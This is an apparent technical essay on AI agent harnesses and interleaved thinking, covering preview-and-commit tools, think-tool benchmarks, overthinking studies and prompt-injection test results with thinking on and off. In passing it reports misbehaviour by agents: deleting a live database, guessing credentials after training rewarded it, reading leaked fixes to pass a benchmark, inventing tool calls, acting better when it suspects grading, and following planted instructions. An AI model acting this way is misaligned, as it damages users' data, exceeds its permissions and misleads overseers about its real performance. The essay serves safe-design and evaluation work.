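The harness can run the calls in a response one at a time, stop after a failure, and return an error for each remaining call with a short explanation, such as "Not executed: the preceding write_file call failed." The model can then think again in the next request. Anthropic requires this procedure for its computer-use and browser tools. With other tools, if a batch mixes reads and deletions, the harness could run only the reads and return the deletions unexecuted, so that the model sees the results before deciding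 whether to delete. The `disable_parallel_tool_use` setting limits Claude to one call per response, which means more requests.

When an agent requests independent reads together, it loses the chance to reconsider between them, but this usually matters little. Anthropic suggests reminding Fable 5.1 to request all independent items together, because in coding and computer-use loops the model sometimes requests them one by one, which uses extra time and tokens without improving the answers. The lost chance matters more for writes, because the model has to judge in advance whether they are independent. Two deletions may look unrelated until the result of the first shows that the agent is logged in to the wrong account.

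A script can contain any number of actions, and the model sees only what the script outputs at the end. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature in which Claude writes Python code that calls the developer's tools. The code pauses at each tool call while the harness runs the tool, and the result goes to the code without entering the model's context. In Anthropic's example, one script looks up the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who went over budget.

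The saving is a good reason to use scripts. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic found that the feature cut billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. But if a script lists 200 folders and deletes those that pass a test, the model makes all 200 decisions when it writes the test. This has the same weakness as a rule made at the start, because the model would never see the note about the court case unless the script printed it.

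The designer can let scripts call read-only tools but not the deletion tool. A script could then list all 200 folders and print a table of owners and dates, and the model could think about the table before deleting anything. Each tool has an `allowed_callers` field for this, but Anthropic says only that the field "guides" Claude. For a stricter limit, the harness can check the `caller` field on each call and refuse any deletion that comes from a script.

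Ordinary shell scripts are harder to control because the harness receives a single command rather than the individual actions inside it. The designer therefore has to limit what the shell is allowed to do, for example by withholding deletion credentials from it and offering deletion only as a separate tool. In the PocketOS case, access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from one environment into another.

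A developer can force the model to call a tool, or one particular tool, in its next response. As of November 2026, Anthropic says that wherever Claude accepts this setting, the response starts with the tool call and contains no thinking block. A harness that forces a call to the deletion tool right after the listing therefore keeps the model from thinking just when the listing has made thinking useful.

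Several of the newest models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models from 5.1 on) now reject forced tool use with an error, as does the older mode with a manual thinking budget. On the others, the designer can let the model choose the tool and explain in the prompt when to use each one. Designers who want output in a fixed format can use separate settings for that, which leave the model free to think first. Forcing a harmless call, such as a listing at the start of the run, has less of a downside because the model can still think once the result arrives.

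Anthropic supports interleaved thinking only for tools that the model uses through the Messages API, its standard interface for sending requests to Claude. Some harnesses have the model write commands as ordinary text, which a separate program extracts and runs. Developers can't count on interleaved thinking between those commands, but they can fix this by defining each action as a tool in the request.

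Background jobs cause a related problem even within the API. If an agent starts a clean-up job and the tool returns only the job's number, the job can delete hundreds of folders before the model receives another result. A designer can have the job stop and return a result after each stage.

**Steps at which the model doesn't think.** With adaptive thinking, the model may not think at a step even when it can. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, as of late 2026 the model typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after new user input. It can skip thinking in later requests that only process tool results, even at `xhigh` and `max`, the two highest effort levels. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows longer.

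An earlier version of Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, written when Opus 5 was the example model, described Claude as always thinking at those two levels. A developer who chose `max` because of that promise can no longer rely on it. But Anthropic says that its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, think before almost every reply at high effort and above.

This pattern fits poorly with the kind of caution discussed here, because agents usually investigate first and act afterwards. Deletions, payments and final reports tend to come late in a run, after many tool results and long after the user's last message, which is when Anthropic's description suggests agents think least. In the storage example, the agent may think at length about how to find old folders and hardly at all about the one folder that matters.

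Sonnet 5.5's lowest thinking setting is called `between_tools`, a name that is easy to misread. It turns off up-front thinking. The model still writes progress updates between tool calls, but these are not reasoning.

The harness can make sure a dangerous step starts with fresh input. When the investigation is over, it can end the turn and send the findings back as a new user message, since the first request after user input usually gets the most reasoning. Settings and prompts can also make thinking more likely at a given step, as a later section explains. None of these measures guarantees that the model will think, so an irreversible action also needs a check that works when it doesn't.

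### Splitting an action into a preview and a commit

One way to add such a check is to split a dangerous action between two tools. For the storage task, a `preview_delete` tool could take a folder's path and, without changing anything, return the number of files, their owners, the date of the latest change, the location of any backups, and a one-time code. A second tool, `commit_delete`, would accept only that code.

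The model can't preview and commit in the same response, because the code doesn't exist until the preview has run. The preview's result has to go back to the model in a new request, so the model can think right before the deletion. Even if it skips the thinking, the facts it needs are now at the end of its input. A script could still read the code and pass it to the commit, so the harness should also refuse commits that come from scripts.

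The system can change between the preview and the commit. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a data snapshot as validated and ready for release. Before the agent releases it, another process may add a routine audit note, which changes the snapshot's version number but leaves it safe to release. Or a new validation may fail, which also changes the version number but makes the release unsafe. A commit tool that refuses whenever the version has changed would block both releases, while one that checks at commit time whether the snapshot is still valid would block only the unsafe one. The model can't replace this check by thinking more, because it reasons from the state it last read.

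Some actions, such as sending an email, leave no folder to inspect and need a different kind of preview. The harness can hold the finished message and send it later. *Cordon* (Chen and Dong, 2026) proposes a system that does this for whole tasks. It makes reversible changes in a separate copy of the data, puts messages and other outward-facing actions in an outbox, and carries them out only after validating the task's effects together. The agent can therefore work through many steps before any of them has consequences. Chen and Dong report fewer failures involving irreversible effects, with a modest increase in approvals and delay and no loss on harmless tasks.

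*Cordon* checks effects at the end, while *MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, places a gate before each irreversible call but not before reversible ones. In its example, an agent wants to refund a customer but has only a provisional note that the customer is eligible. The gate blocks the refund and returns the reason. The agent can then confirm the note, withdraw it or resolve a conflict with another agent's records, and try again. Like a surprising tool result, each refusal gives the model something new to think about just before the action. The researchers also measure how often the gate blocks calls that it should have let through.

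Other systems rely on undoing mistakes afterwards, and *POLAR* describes two of them. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a task in advance and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions taken so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. *POLAR* objects that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run, when it may be too late to find out that a step doesn't work. In the PocketOS case, a preview that included the recovery plan could have shown that the backups would disappear along with the database.

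Splitting every action this way would slow an agent down for little benefit, since each split adds at least one request. A designer can split only the actions that are hard to undo and group the rest. For instance, one preview can cover all 200 folders, and one commit can name those the agent has decided to delete. The preview will still contain only what its designer thought to include. If it reports owners and dates but not file names, the model won't see the note about the court case unless it opens the folder.

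## Does thinking after tool results improve an agent's work?

The evidence is mixed. In several experiments, agents solved more tasks when they could think between tool calls, with gains of about 2 to more than 20 percentage points. In others, the extra thinking made no difference or made results worse. Very few experiments separate the effect of thinking after a tool result from that of thinking before the first call. Most either remove all reasoning from the comparison group or change the effort level, which alters the thinking at every step.

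### A tool that only records a thought

Anthropic proposed the "think" tool in March 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not think after a tool result. Developers define it like any other tool. The definition, reprinted in Willison (2025), *The "think" tool*, has one text input, the thought, and a description for the model stating that calling the tool brings no new information and changes no data.

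A thought can still affect the run because it stays in Claude's input when Claude chooses its next action. Each thought requires an extra request.

Anthropic tested the tool mainly on *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records while following a written policy. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

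In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return is the only change in the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Every task has one correct final state, so scoring needs no human judge. However, a policy violation affects the score only if it changes the final state or the required information. For example, an agent can pass even if it violates the policy by processing the return without first asking the customer to confirm.

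τ-bench reports its results as pass^k, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k separate runs, averaged over tasks. If an agent solves a task in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent solves a task in 6 of 8 runs. Then pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75, but pass^4 is only 15/70, or 0.21. The more common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and here pass@4 is 1, because any four runs include a success. A customer who contacts the company once gets one run, so a company that handles thousands of similar requests cares about pass^k. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks at pass^1 and fewer than 25% at pass^8.

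### What the think tool did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

On the airline tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass^1 score rose from 0.370 without the tool to 0.570 with the tool and an optimised prompt, which is about ten more tasks out of 50. On the retail tasks, it rose from 0.783 to 0.812 with the tool and no special prompt, which is about three more tasks out of 115. Anthropic says the improvements held for pass^k up to k = 5.

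Anthropic attributes the larger airline gain to the complexity of the airline policy. An earlier experiment by Yao and colleagues fits that explanation. When they deleted the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while its retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. An agent can handle many retail requests with common sense, but the airline tasks depend on rules about baggage, cabins and membership tiers that it has to look up and apply.

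The airline figure, however, reflects both the tool and the optimised prompt, which contained examples of how to reason about a customer's request. Anthropic tested four versions of the agent: no thinking, extended thinking, the tool, and the tool with the examples. It didn't test the examples with no thinking or with extended thinking, so they may account for much of the gain. Without the examples, the tool beat the baseline but scored about the same as extended thinking, which this model could use only after a message from the user.

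That tie is less surprising in customer service than it would be in coding. The simulated customer writes several messages in a conversation, and each one starts a new turn, so with extended thinking Claude could reason several times per task, often with earlier tool results already in its input. A coding agent that gets only one instruction would have had only one chance to reason.

Anthropic also added a version of the tool to its set-up for SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects. It found an average gain of 1.6% when it compared 30 runs with the tool to 144 without. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). It is about one and a half times the typical spread between runs, so that spread is near 1.1%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the version with the tool would do worse about one time in seven when each version is run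 once.

All of these results come from the company that sells the model. The year before, Yao and colleagues, who had no stake in Claude, had found that adding a "think" function did not improve performance on τ-bench. They suggested that most models with built-in tool calling had not been trained to reason that way. In the same paper, agents that wrote their tool calls as plain text did better when they wrote a thought before each action, as in ReAct, than when they wrote only the action. With the strongest models, built-in tool calling beat both text methods.

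Anthropic no longer recommends the tool for most uses. It explains in a later note on its post that extended thinking has improved and now offers similar benefits with better integration and performance. In its current prompting guide, Anthropic also claims that adaptive thinking "reliably drives better performance than extended thinking" in internal evaluations, but it gives no figures. Adaptive thinking changes both where the model reasons and how much, so a gain could come from either change.

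### Ablations outside the vendors

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) of Dartmouth College ran an ablation on their own think tool, removing it to measure what it contributed. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2 with its built-in thinking turned off. "Explorer" agents looked for patterns, and "definer" agents then wrote the rule as a Python program.

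The definers solved 57.50% of 400 puzzles within two attempts with a think tool and 51.75% without it, a difference of 23 puzzles. Without the tool, they could still reason inside a text field of another tool, so the drop came from losing a separate place to think rather than from losing all reasoning.

A second ablation in the same paper casts doubt on whether thinking after results produced the gain. After writing a program, a definer could see which example grids the program got wrong and revise it once. When Moghe and Chin removed this step, the score fell by only 0.75 points, or three puzzles. Most of the think tool's benefit therefore probably came from reasoning before the first program.

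The largest gains come from training models to reason between tool calls. *DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Harbin Institute of Technology, trained two small open models to solve maths problems by writing Python code, reading the output and continuing. It trained one copy of each model to reason before every step and another to act without reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the copy of Qwen2.5-7B that reasoned scored 38.3% and the other 15.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the scores were 36.2% and 17.1%. On MATH500, an easier set, the gaps were smaller, about 5 and 13 points respectively.

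He and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from learning to coordinate tool use with intermediate thinking. Their design can't establish this, because the copies without thinking also lacked reasoning before the first call. Choosing a method is often the hardest part of a competition problem, and the model has to do that before it runs any code. The training examples included deliberate failures, such as corrupted code and simulated time-outs, so the models had practice reasoning about bad results. But He and colleagues did not test how much of the gain came from this practice.

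*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 as agents that perceive a scene and act in it, and had them think before choosing each action. Both models did better on perception and planning, but their success rates fell significantly on alignment and navigation, which need precise movements. Thinking at every step seems to help when the agent has to work out what a situation means, and to hurt when the next action is a small adjustment.

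None of these experiments isolates interleaved thinking, which would require letting both groups think before the first call but only one group think after results. Some vendors' definitions also make that comparison harder to set up. For example, MiniMax counts retained reasoning as part of interleaved thinking in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

### Turning up the effort

Researchers can't easily stop a closed model from thinking after tool results, so many vary the effort setting instead. Higher effort usually means more reasoning before the first call and between calls, but it can also mean more calls.

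*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large agent evaluation independent of the model vendors, compared runs with no or low reasoning to runs with high reasoning. It tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini on several benchmarks. Higher reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Results for 2026 models look better on some tasks. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), an agent completes an episode only by solving all five of its tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro went from low to high reasoning, the share of episodes it completed rose from 55% to 100%. In a harder version of the benchmark, called drift, it rose from 10% to 90%. Each figure is based on 20 episodes. Claude Sonnet 5 also solved more tasks at higher effort. *ScrambleToolBench* attributes the gains to fewer failed searches and found no sign that either agent had discovered the more efficient way to recover after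 a failure.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight 2026 models at several effort levels. Most of the team works at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, including some of those tested, but has no stake in the closed ones. The agentic benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro, which has repairs to large code projects. Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but still failed some that they had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, losing eight and gaining five.

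Much of this could be luck, because Sun and colleagues ran each agentic task only once per effort level. In a smaller study with four runs per task, they found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The results therefore show only that a single run at high effort may fail where one at low effort succeeded, not that higher effort makes an agent worse at particular tasks.

Sun and colleagues also found that a benchmark can overstate the benefit of high effort. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the correct fix is sometimes still in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. After they removed the history and restricted network access, the model's score at extra-high effort dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more thinking may therefore have come from looking up the answer more often.

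Turning reasoning off was a poor choice for at least one model. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, about four times the 5.4 it averaged at low effort. A little thinking may therefore save an agent many trial-and-error calls, even when the success rate stays the same.

Some experiments can't detect an improvement because the task is too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), the researchers ran Claude Opus 5 on two software tasks at five effort levels, and its scores were the same at every level. One task seemed to leave room for improvement because the agent passed only 29 of 31 checks. But the two failures came from faults in the checks, and after the researchers fixed them, the agent passed all 31 at every level. The researchers warn against concluding that effort doesn't matter.

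### When thinking takes the place of looking

Thinking can hurt an agent if it replaces the tool call that would have settled the question. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, gave this problem its name in research on agents. They examined about 4,000 runs by 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark that human reviewers had checked, and found three patterns:

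- **Analysis paralysis:** the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- **Rogue actions:** after an error, the agent issues a chain of dependent actions without waiting for any result.
- **Premature disengagement:** the agent stops because it has predicted the outcome and never checks it.

In all three, the agent relies on its own prediction of what a tool would return. Interleaved thinking is different because the agent reasons about a result it has already received. The same model can do too much of one and too little of the other.

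Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate each run from 0 to 10 for overthinking, without telling it whether the fix had worked. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher ratings fixed fewer bugs. This is a correlation, and failure could be causing the overthinking, since an agent stuck on a hard bug may plan more because nothing it tries works.

The study's results for OpenAI's o1 suggest that simply cutting the reasoning doesn't help. At low effort, o1 fixed fewer bugs than at high effort (21.0% versus 29.1%) and had a higher average overthinking rating (2.77 versus 2.43). Changing how the model called its tools made a larger difference. When the harness switched from plain-text commands to native function calls, o1 at high effort fixed 47.7% of the bugs, up from 29.1%, and its overthinking rating fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that native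 calls explain the whole gain, because the same switch raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of tool calling over several turns.

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes similar failures in an "orchestrator", a model that assigns work to tools. In one case, the orchestrator did a calculation in its reasoning and reached a confident wrong answer without calling the code tool, which the version without thinking used correctly. In another, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. In a third, it searched for confirmation of a strong prior belief, while the version without thinking sent a neutral query and found the answer in one call. These selected cases show how thinking can go wrong, but not how often it does.

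Newer models still overthink, but increasingly by checking their work too much. Sun and colleagues labelled agents' behaviour on a sample of tasks and found that models checked their work more at higher effort, whether or not they solved the task. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's test rejected the output, while the low-effort run passed.

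Anthropic's prompting guide, as of November 2026, warns that Claude Opus 4.6 may think extensively and gather more context than a task needs. It suggests telling the model to choose an approach and revisit the decision only if new information directly contradicts its reasoning. This limits needless reconsideration but still lets the model change course after a surprising tool result. There is also evidence that current agents can do without much of their reasoning. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed 41–46% of Kimi K3's reasoning during runs while largely preserving its results.

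### Invented tool calls

Training a model to reason can also make it more likely to call tools that don't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this with 296 requests that each required a particular tool, which they withheld. In one version, the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it couldn't help. Another language model judged how often the tested model invented a tool or misused the one it had.

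| Model | No tool available | Only an unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained on tool use without a thinking step | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained on tool use with a thinking step | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

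The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B used the same data and rewards, so Yin and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to the reasoning step. Training on school maths problems without tools also raised the rate. They argue that training on reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. It is also possible that the version with a thinking step learned more from the training, which rewarded calling tools. That version scored 0.45 on the tool-use task, against 0.28 for the other version and 0.22 for the model before training.

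The Qwen3 rows are closer to the choice a developer faces, because they compare the same model with thinking on and off. When the model had no tools, thinking added only 4 invented responses out of 296 for the smaller model and 11 for the larger. The one large increase came when the smaller model had an unsuitable tool. In every row, the model made its decision in its first response, before any tool result arrived, so the test is evidence about reasoning in general and can't show whether thinking after a result leads to more invented calls.

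It is unclear whether the closed models of late 2026 still show the effect. The models in the table are small or mid-sized open ones, and the rates differ widely between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 generations. A developer can test a current agent by asking it for something that none of its tools can do, once with thinking on and once with thinking off where the model allows it, and counting the invented calls.

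## Does thinking between steps make agents more careful?

Thinking between steps makes some agents more careful in some situations, but in others it has no clear effect or makes them less careful. The most direct evidence is on prompt injection, where thinking helps some models and hurts others, and can even help a model against one attack but hurt it against another. The evidence on destructive actions, such as deleting data, is mostly indirect.

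A test of carefulness has to count both the harmful actions an agent takes and the harmless ones it needlessly refuses. A high success rate doesn't show that an agent is careful, because the agent can do damage on the way to finishing a task. Counting only harmful actions isn't enough either, because an agent can avoid all damage by doing nothing.

Interleaved thinking gives an agent a chance to be careful, but doesn't ensure that it will be. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder and gets the error "permission denied". After thinking about the error, it may conclude that it lacks the authority and ask the user, or it may look for another account that has permission. Its training affects which it does. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, some training environments for computer use accidentally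 rewarded the model for guessing credentials. Related behaviour then appeared outside those environments, and Anthropic removed the faulty training environments from future runs. An agent with this habit might use the thinking after a failed login to come up with more passwords.

### Prompt injection with thinking on and off

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the comparisons for Anthropic with an automated attacker called Shade. Shade plants instructions in the material an agent reads during a task and improves its attacks over many attempts. For the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then ran it unchanged against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. A second version of Shade trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The computer-use test, in which the agent operates a graphical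 interface, had 14 scenarios.

The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent followed the planted instruction when it had no extra safeguards. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt.

| Test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 3.61% (29 of 40) |
| Coding, first attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7 of 40) | 0.15% (4 of 40) |
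| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 84.94% (40 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 40.30% (40 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% (1 of 14) | 3.57% (4 of 14) |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 4.86% (7 of 14) |

In computer use, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 both resisted attacks better with thinking on. In coding, the effect depended on the model and the attacker. Thinking made Opus 5 more resistant to the first attacker but less resistant to the stronger one. The reverse was true for Sonnet 5, and thinking halved the stronger attacker's success rate against it.

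Some of these differences are too small to trust. For Sonnet 5 and the first attacker, the two rates amount to about 24 and 12 successful attempts out of 8,000. The computer-use difference for Opus 5 is much larger, at 5 successful attempts versus about 100 out of 2,800, but the 5 came from one scenario and the 100 from only four. Repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent, because an agent that falls for an attack once will often fall for it again.

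VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, with thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 86% of attacks would have succeeded within only ten attempts (1 − 0.822¹⁰). Some scenarios must therefore be much easier to attack than others, so the number of scenarios is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of attempts.

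The coding results for Opus 5 also come from a mixture of two models. When a safety classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer it instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the Opus 5 requests that received a valid response. Sonnet 5 had no such replacements in that test, so its results are easier to interpret.

The comparison between running with and without thinking is also quite new for the Claude 5 models. These models think by default, and Gray Swan's earlier tests did not explicitly turn thinking off, so the runs that earlier system cards labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking. Anthropic corrected the settings for its September 2026 card. Fable 5.1 can't be compared this way because developers cannot turn its thinking off.

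Thinking seems to have helped an older model, Opus 4.5. Coder Legion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a community write-up, reports that coding attacks on this model succeeded 17.5% of the time within 200 attempts without thinking and 10.0% with thinking. If the test used 40 scenarios, as the 2026 tests did, these rates correspond to seven and four scenarios. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in both modes, so that test can't show whether thinking helped it. A trade article, *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Anthropic found extended thinking made this model more susceptible to certain attacks. This account is second-hand, but in the September results, Opus 5 was also more susceptible to the stronger attacker with thinking.

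Anthropic reports the rates without explaining them, but there are plausible reasons for an effect in either direction. A model that thinks after reading a file can note that an instruction came from the file and not from the user, as with the invoice that gave a new bank account.

Thinking may also help the attacker. A planted instruction can look like part of the job, such as a set-up command that the project supposedly needs to run its tests. A model that reasons about how to get the tests running may conclude that the command serves the user's goal, and that written conclusion stays in its context at later steps. A model that moves straight to its next edit may never take up the instruction. Attacks that Gray Swan tuned on earlier models may also work better against a new model with thinking on than with it off, or the reverse.

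Developers can add protection that doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. Anthropic uses probes, which inspect tool results and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. With probes on, the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Opus 5 fell to 18.21% with thinking and 17.00% without, so the probes made far more difference than the thinking setting. For Sonnet 5 without thinking, the probes lowered the rate only from 40.30% to 37.51%, while thinking alone lowered it to 19.47%. In computer use with probes on, Sonnet 5 did slightly better without thinking (1.04%) than with it (1.46%). To find out which protection matters more, a developer has to test the specific model and kind of task.

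### Destructive actions

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In the PocketOS case, an agent deleted a live database while trying to fix a credential problem. To find out whether thinking prevents such accidents, researchers would have to compare how often the same model causes damage with thinking on and off. Anthropic's September card includes two related tests, but neither makes this comparison.

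Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark covers attempts to make an agent destroy data, leak private information, compromise a system or make unintended payments. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. All the models had thinking on, so these results can't show how much of their resistance came from thinking.

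The other test gives agents 112 harmful computer-use tasks, such as unauthorised surveillance, and measures how often they refuse. For the Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic averages the results with and without thinking, which hides any difference. The test also doesn't measure carefulness, since an agent that refuses to spy on people may still delete the wrong folder by accident.

Comparing successive models doesn't settle the question either. Starting with the 4.6 models, Claude thinks between tool calls automatically when adaptive thinking is on. Yet Anthropic noted more "overly agentic behavior" in computer use from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5. It judged that the increase did not affect its decision to release the model. The two models also differed in their training, so the change may be unrelated to thinking.

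A cleaner experiment is possible with Opus 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, because a developer can switch interleaved thinking on and off for these models with the beta header. A researcher could run the same model in three groups:

- **No thinking:** the agent never produces a thinking block.
- **Up-front thinking:** the agent thinks before its first tool call and not after results.
- **Interleaved thinking:** the agent can think before the first call and after each result.

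Each run would start from one user message in a disposable copy of a real system, and the agent would make one call per response. The fact that makes an action dangerous would appear only in a tool result. Each dangerous scenario would have a harmless twin, such as the same folder without another team's recent files. The researcher would check the system's final state and count the dangerous deletions the agent made and the harmless ones it failed to make. The difference between the last two groups would show the effect of thinking after results, including keeping those thoughts in context for the rest of the turn.

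Such an experiment needs many runs, because careful agents rarely do damage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful actions from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent runs in each group has to be about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If thinking halves the rate of harmful actions from 10% to 5%, an experiment needs about 430 runs per group to detect the difference. If it halves the rate from 1% to 0.5%, the experiment needs about 4,700. It also needs many different scenarios, because runs of the same scenario resemble one another. Detecting a halving from one case in 10,000 runs would take about 470,000 runs per group, so researchers have to build scenarios that make harmful actions more likely than they are in ordinary work.

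An agent may recognise tempting scenarios as tests. Anthropic screens its training data for cases in which the model notes in its reasoning that it is being graded. More thinking gives a model more opportunity to notice a test. If the model then behaves better because it expects to be graded, the groups that think will look more careful in the experiment than they would be in real use. Scenarios copied from real incidents and ordinary work would reduce this problem.

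### Reading before editing

A coding agent can reduce the risk of a bad change by first reading the file and the code that depends on it. In April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, argued over evidence that it had stopped doing this when it began to think less. The data came from benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls in one heavy user's logs from 30 January to 1 April. According to TechRadar, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, posted the findings on GitHub.

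The agent went from reading 6.6 files for each file it edited to reading 2.0, and the share of its edits made to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Over roughly the same period, the typical length of a thinking block fell by about three quarters.

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% (72 edits) |
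| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% (3,476 edits) |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% (5,028 edits) |

Claude Code stopped storing readable thinking from early March, so the analysis estimated the length of each thinking block from its encrypted signature. In 7,146 blocks that still had readable text, signature length and text length were closely correlated (r = 0.97). On Claude 4 models that text is a summary, so the estimated character counts don't measure the full reasoning. The fall in signature length is probably real, but it doesn't necessarily mean less thinking per task. If the agent began to think briefly after many tool results instead of at length before the first, the typical block would get shorter even if the total stayed the same.

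Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on GitHub and copied his answer to the Hacker News thread *Issue* (2026). He said that hiding the thinking changed only what users could see, but that two other changes could have shortened it. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking by default on 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, and had lowered the default effort to medium on 3 March. A few minutes before Cherny's comment, noxa, who wrote the report, had posted in the same thread that the drop occurred even with maximum effort and adaptive thinking turned off. Another user wrote that the same settings had restored the earlier quality but used up tokens about 40% faster.

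Even if thinking did become shorter, we can't conclude from the logs that this caused the agent to read less, because several other things changed at the same time.

**The model changed.** Opus 4.6 arrived in the middle of the "good" period, so the baseline may include work by an earlier model.

The user went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. The figures in the table imply that edits rose from about 1,160 in the first period to about 14,900 in the last. The baseline is therefore small and comes from a different style of work. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent starts to handle parts of a job. If a subagent read a file and the main agent then edited it, the analysis might have counted that edit as one without a prior read.

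**The code also changed.** One Hacker News commenter suggested that dozens of agents had added so much code to the projects that good work became harder. A messy project could lead an agent to choose quick fixes no matter how much it thinks.

The timing also fits the explanation poorly. The agent's reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the partial week at the end of January to 6.3 the following week. This was the largest fall in the data, and it came before either of the changes Cherny described. From early March onwards, the estimated length of thinking stayed roughly level at 560 to 600 characters, while reads per edit kept falling, from 2.5 in the first full week of March to 1.6 in the last. A bug that cleared old thinking from some sessions, which Anthropic later described in a review of the incident, can't explain the fall to 2.0 by 23 March because it began on 26 March.

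Claude also wrote the report and attributed each change in behaviour to too little thinking. The logs contain no test of that claim. Another Hacker News user pointed to an independent tracker of Claude Code's performance that showed no decline.

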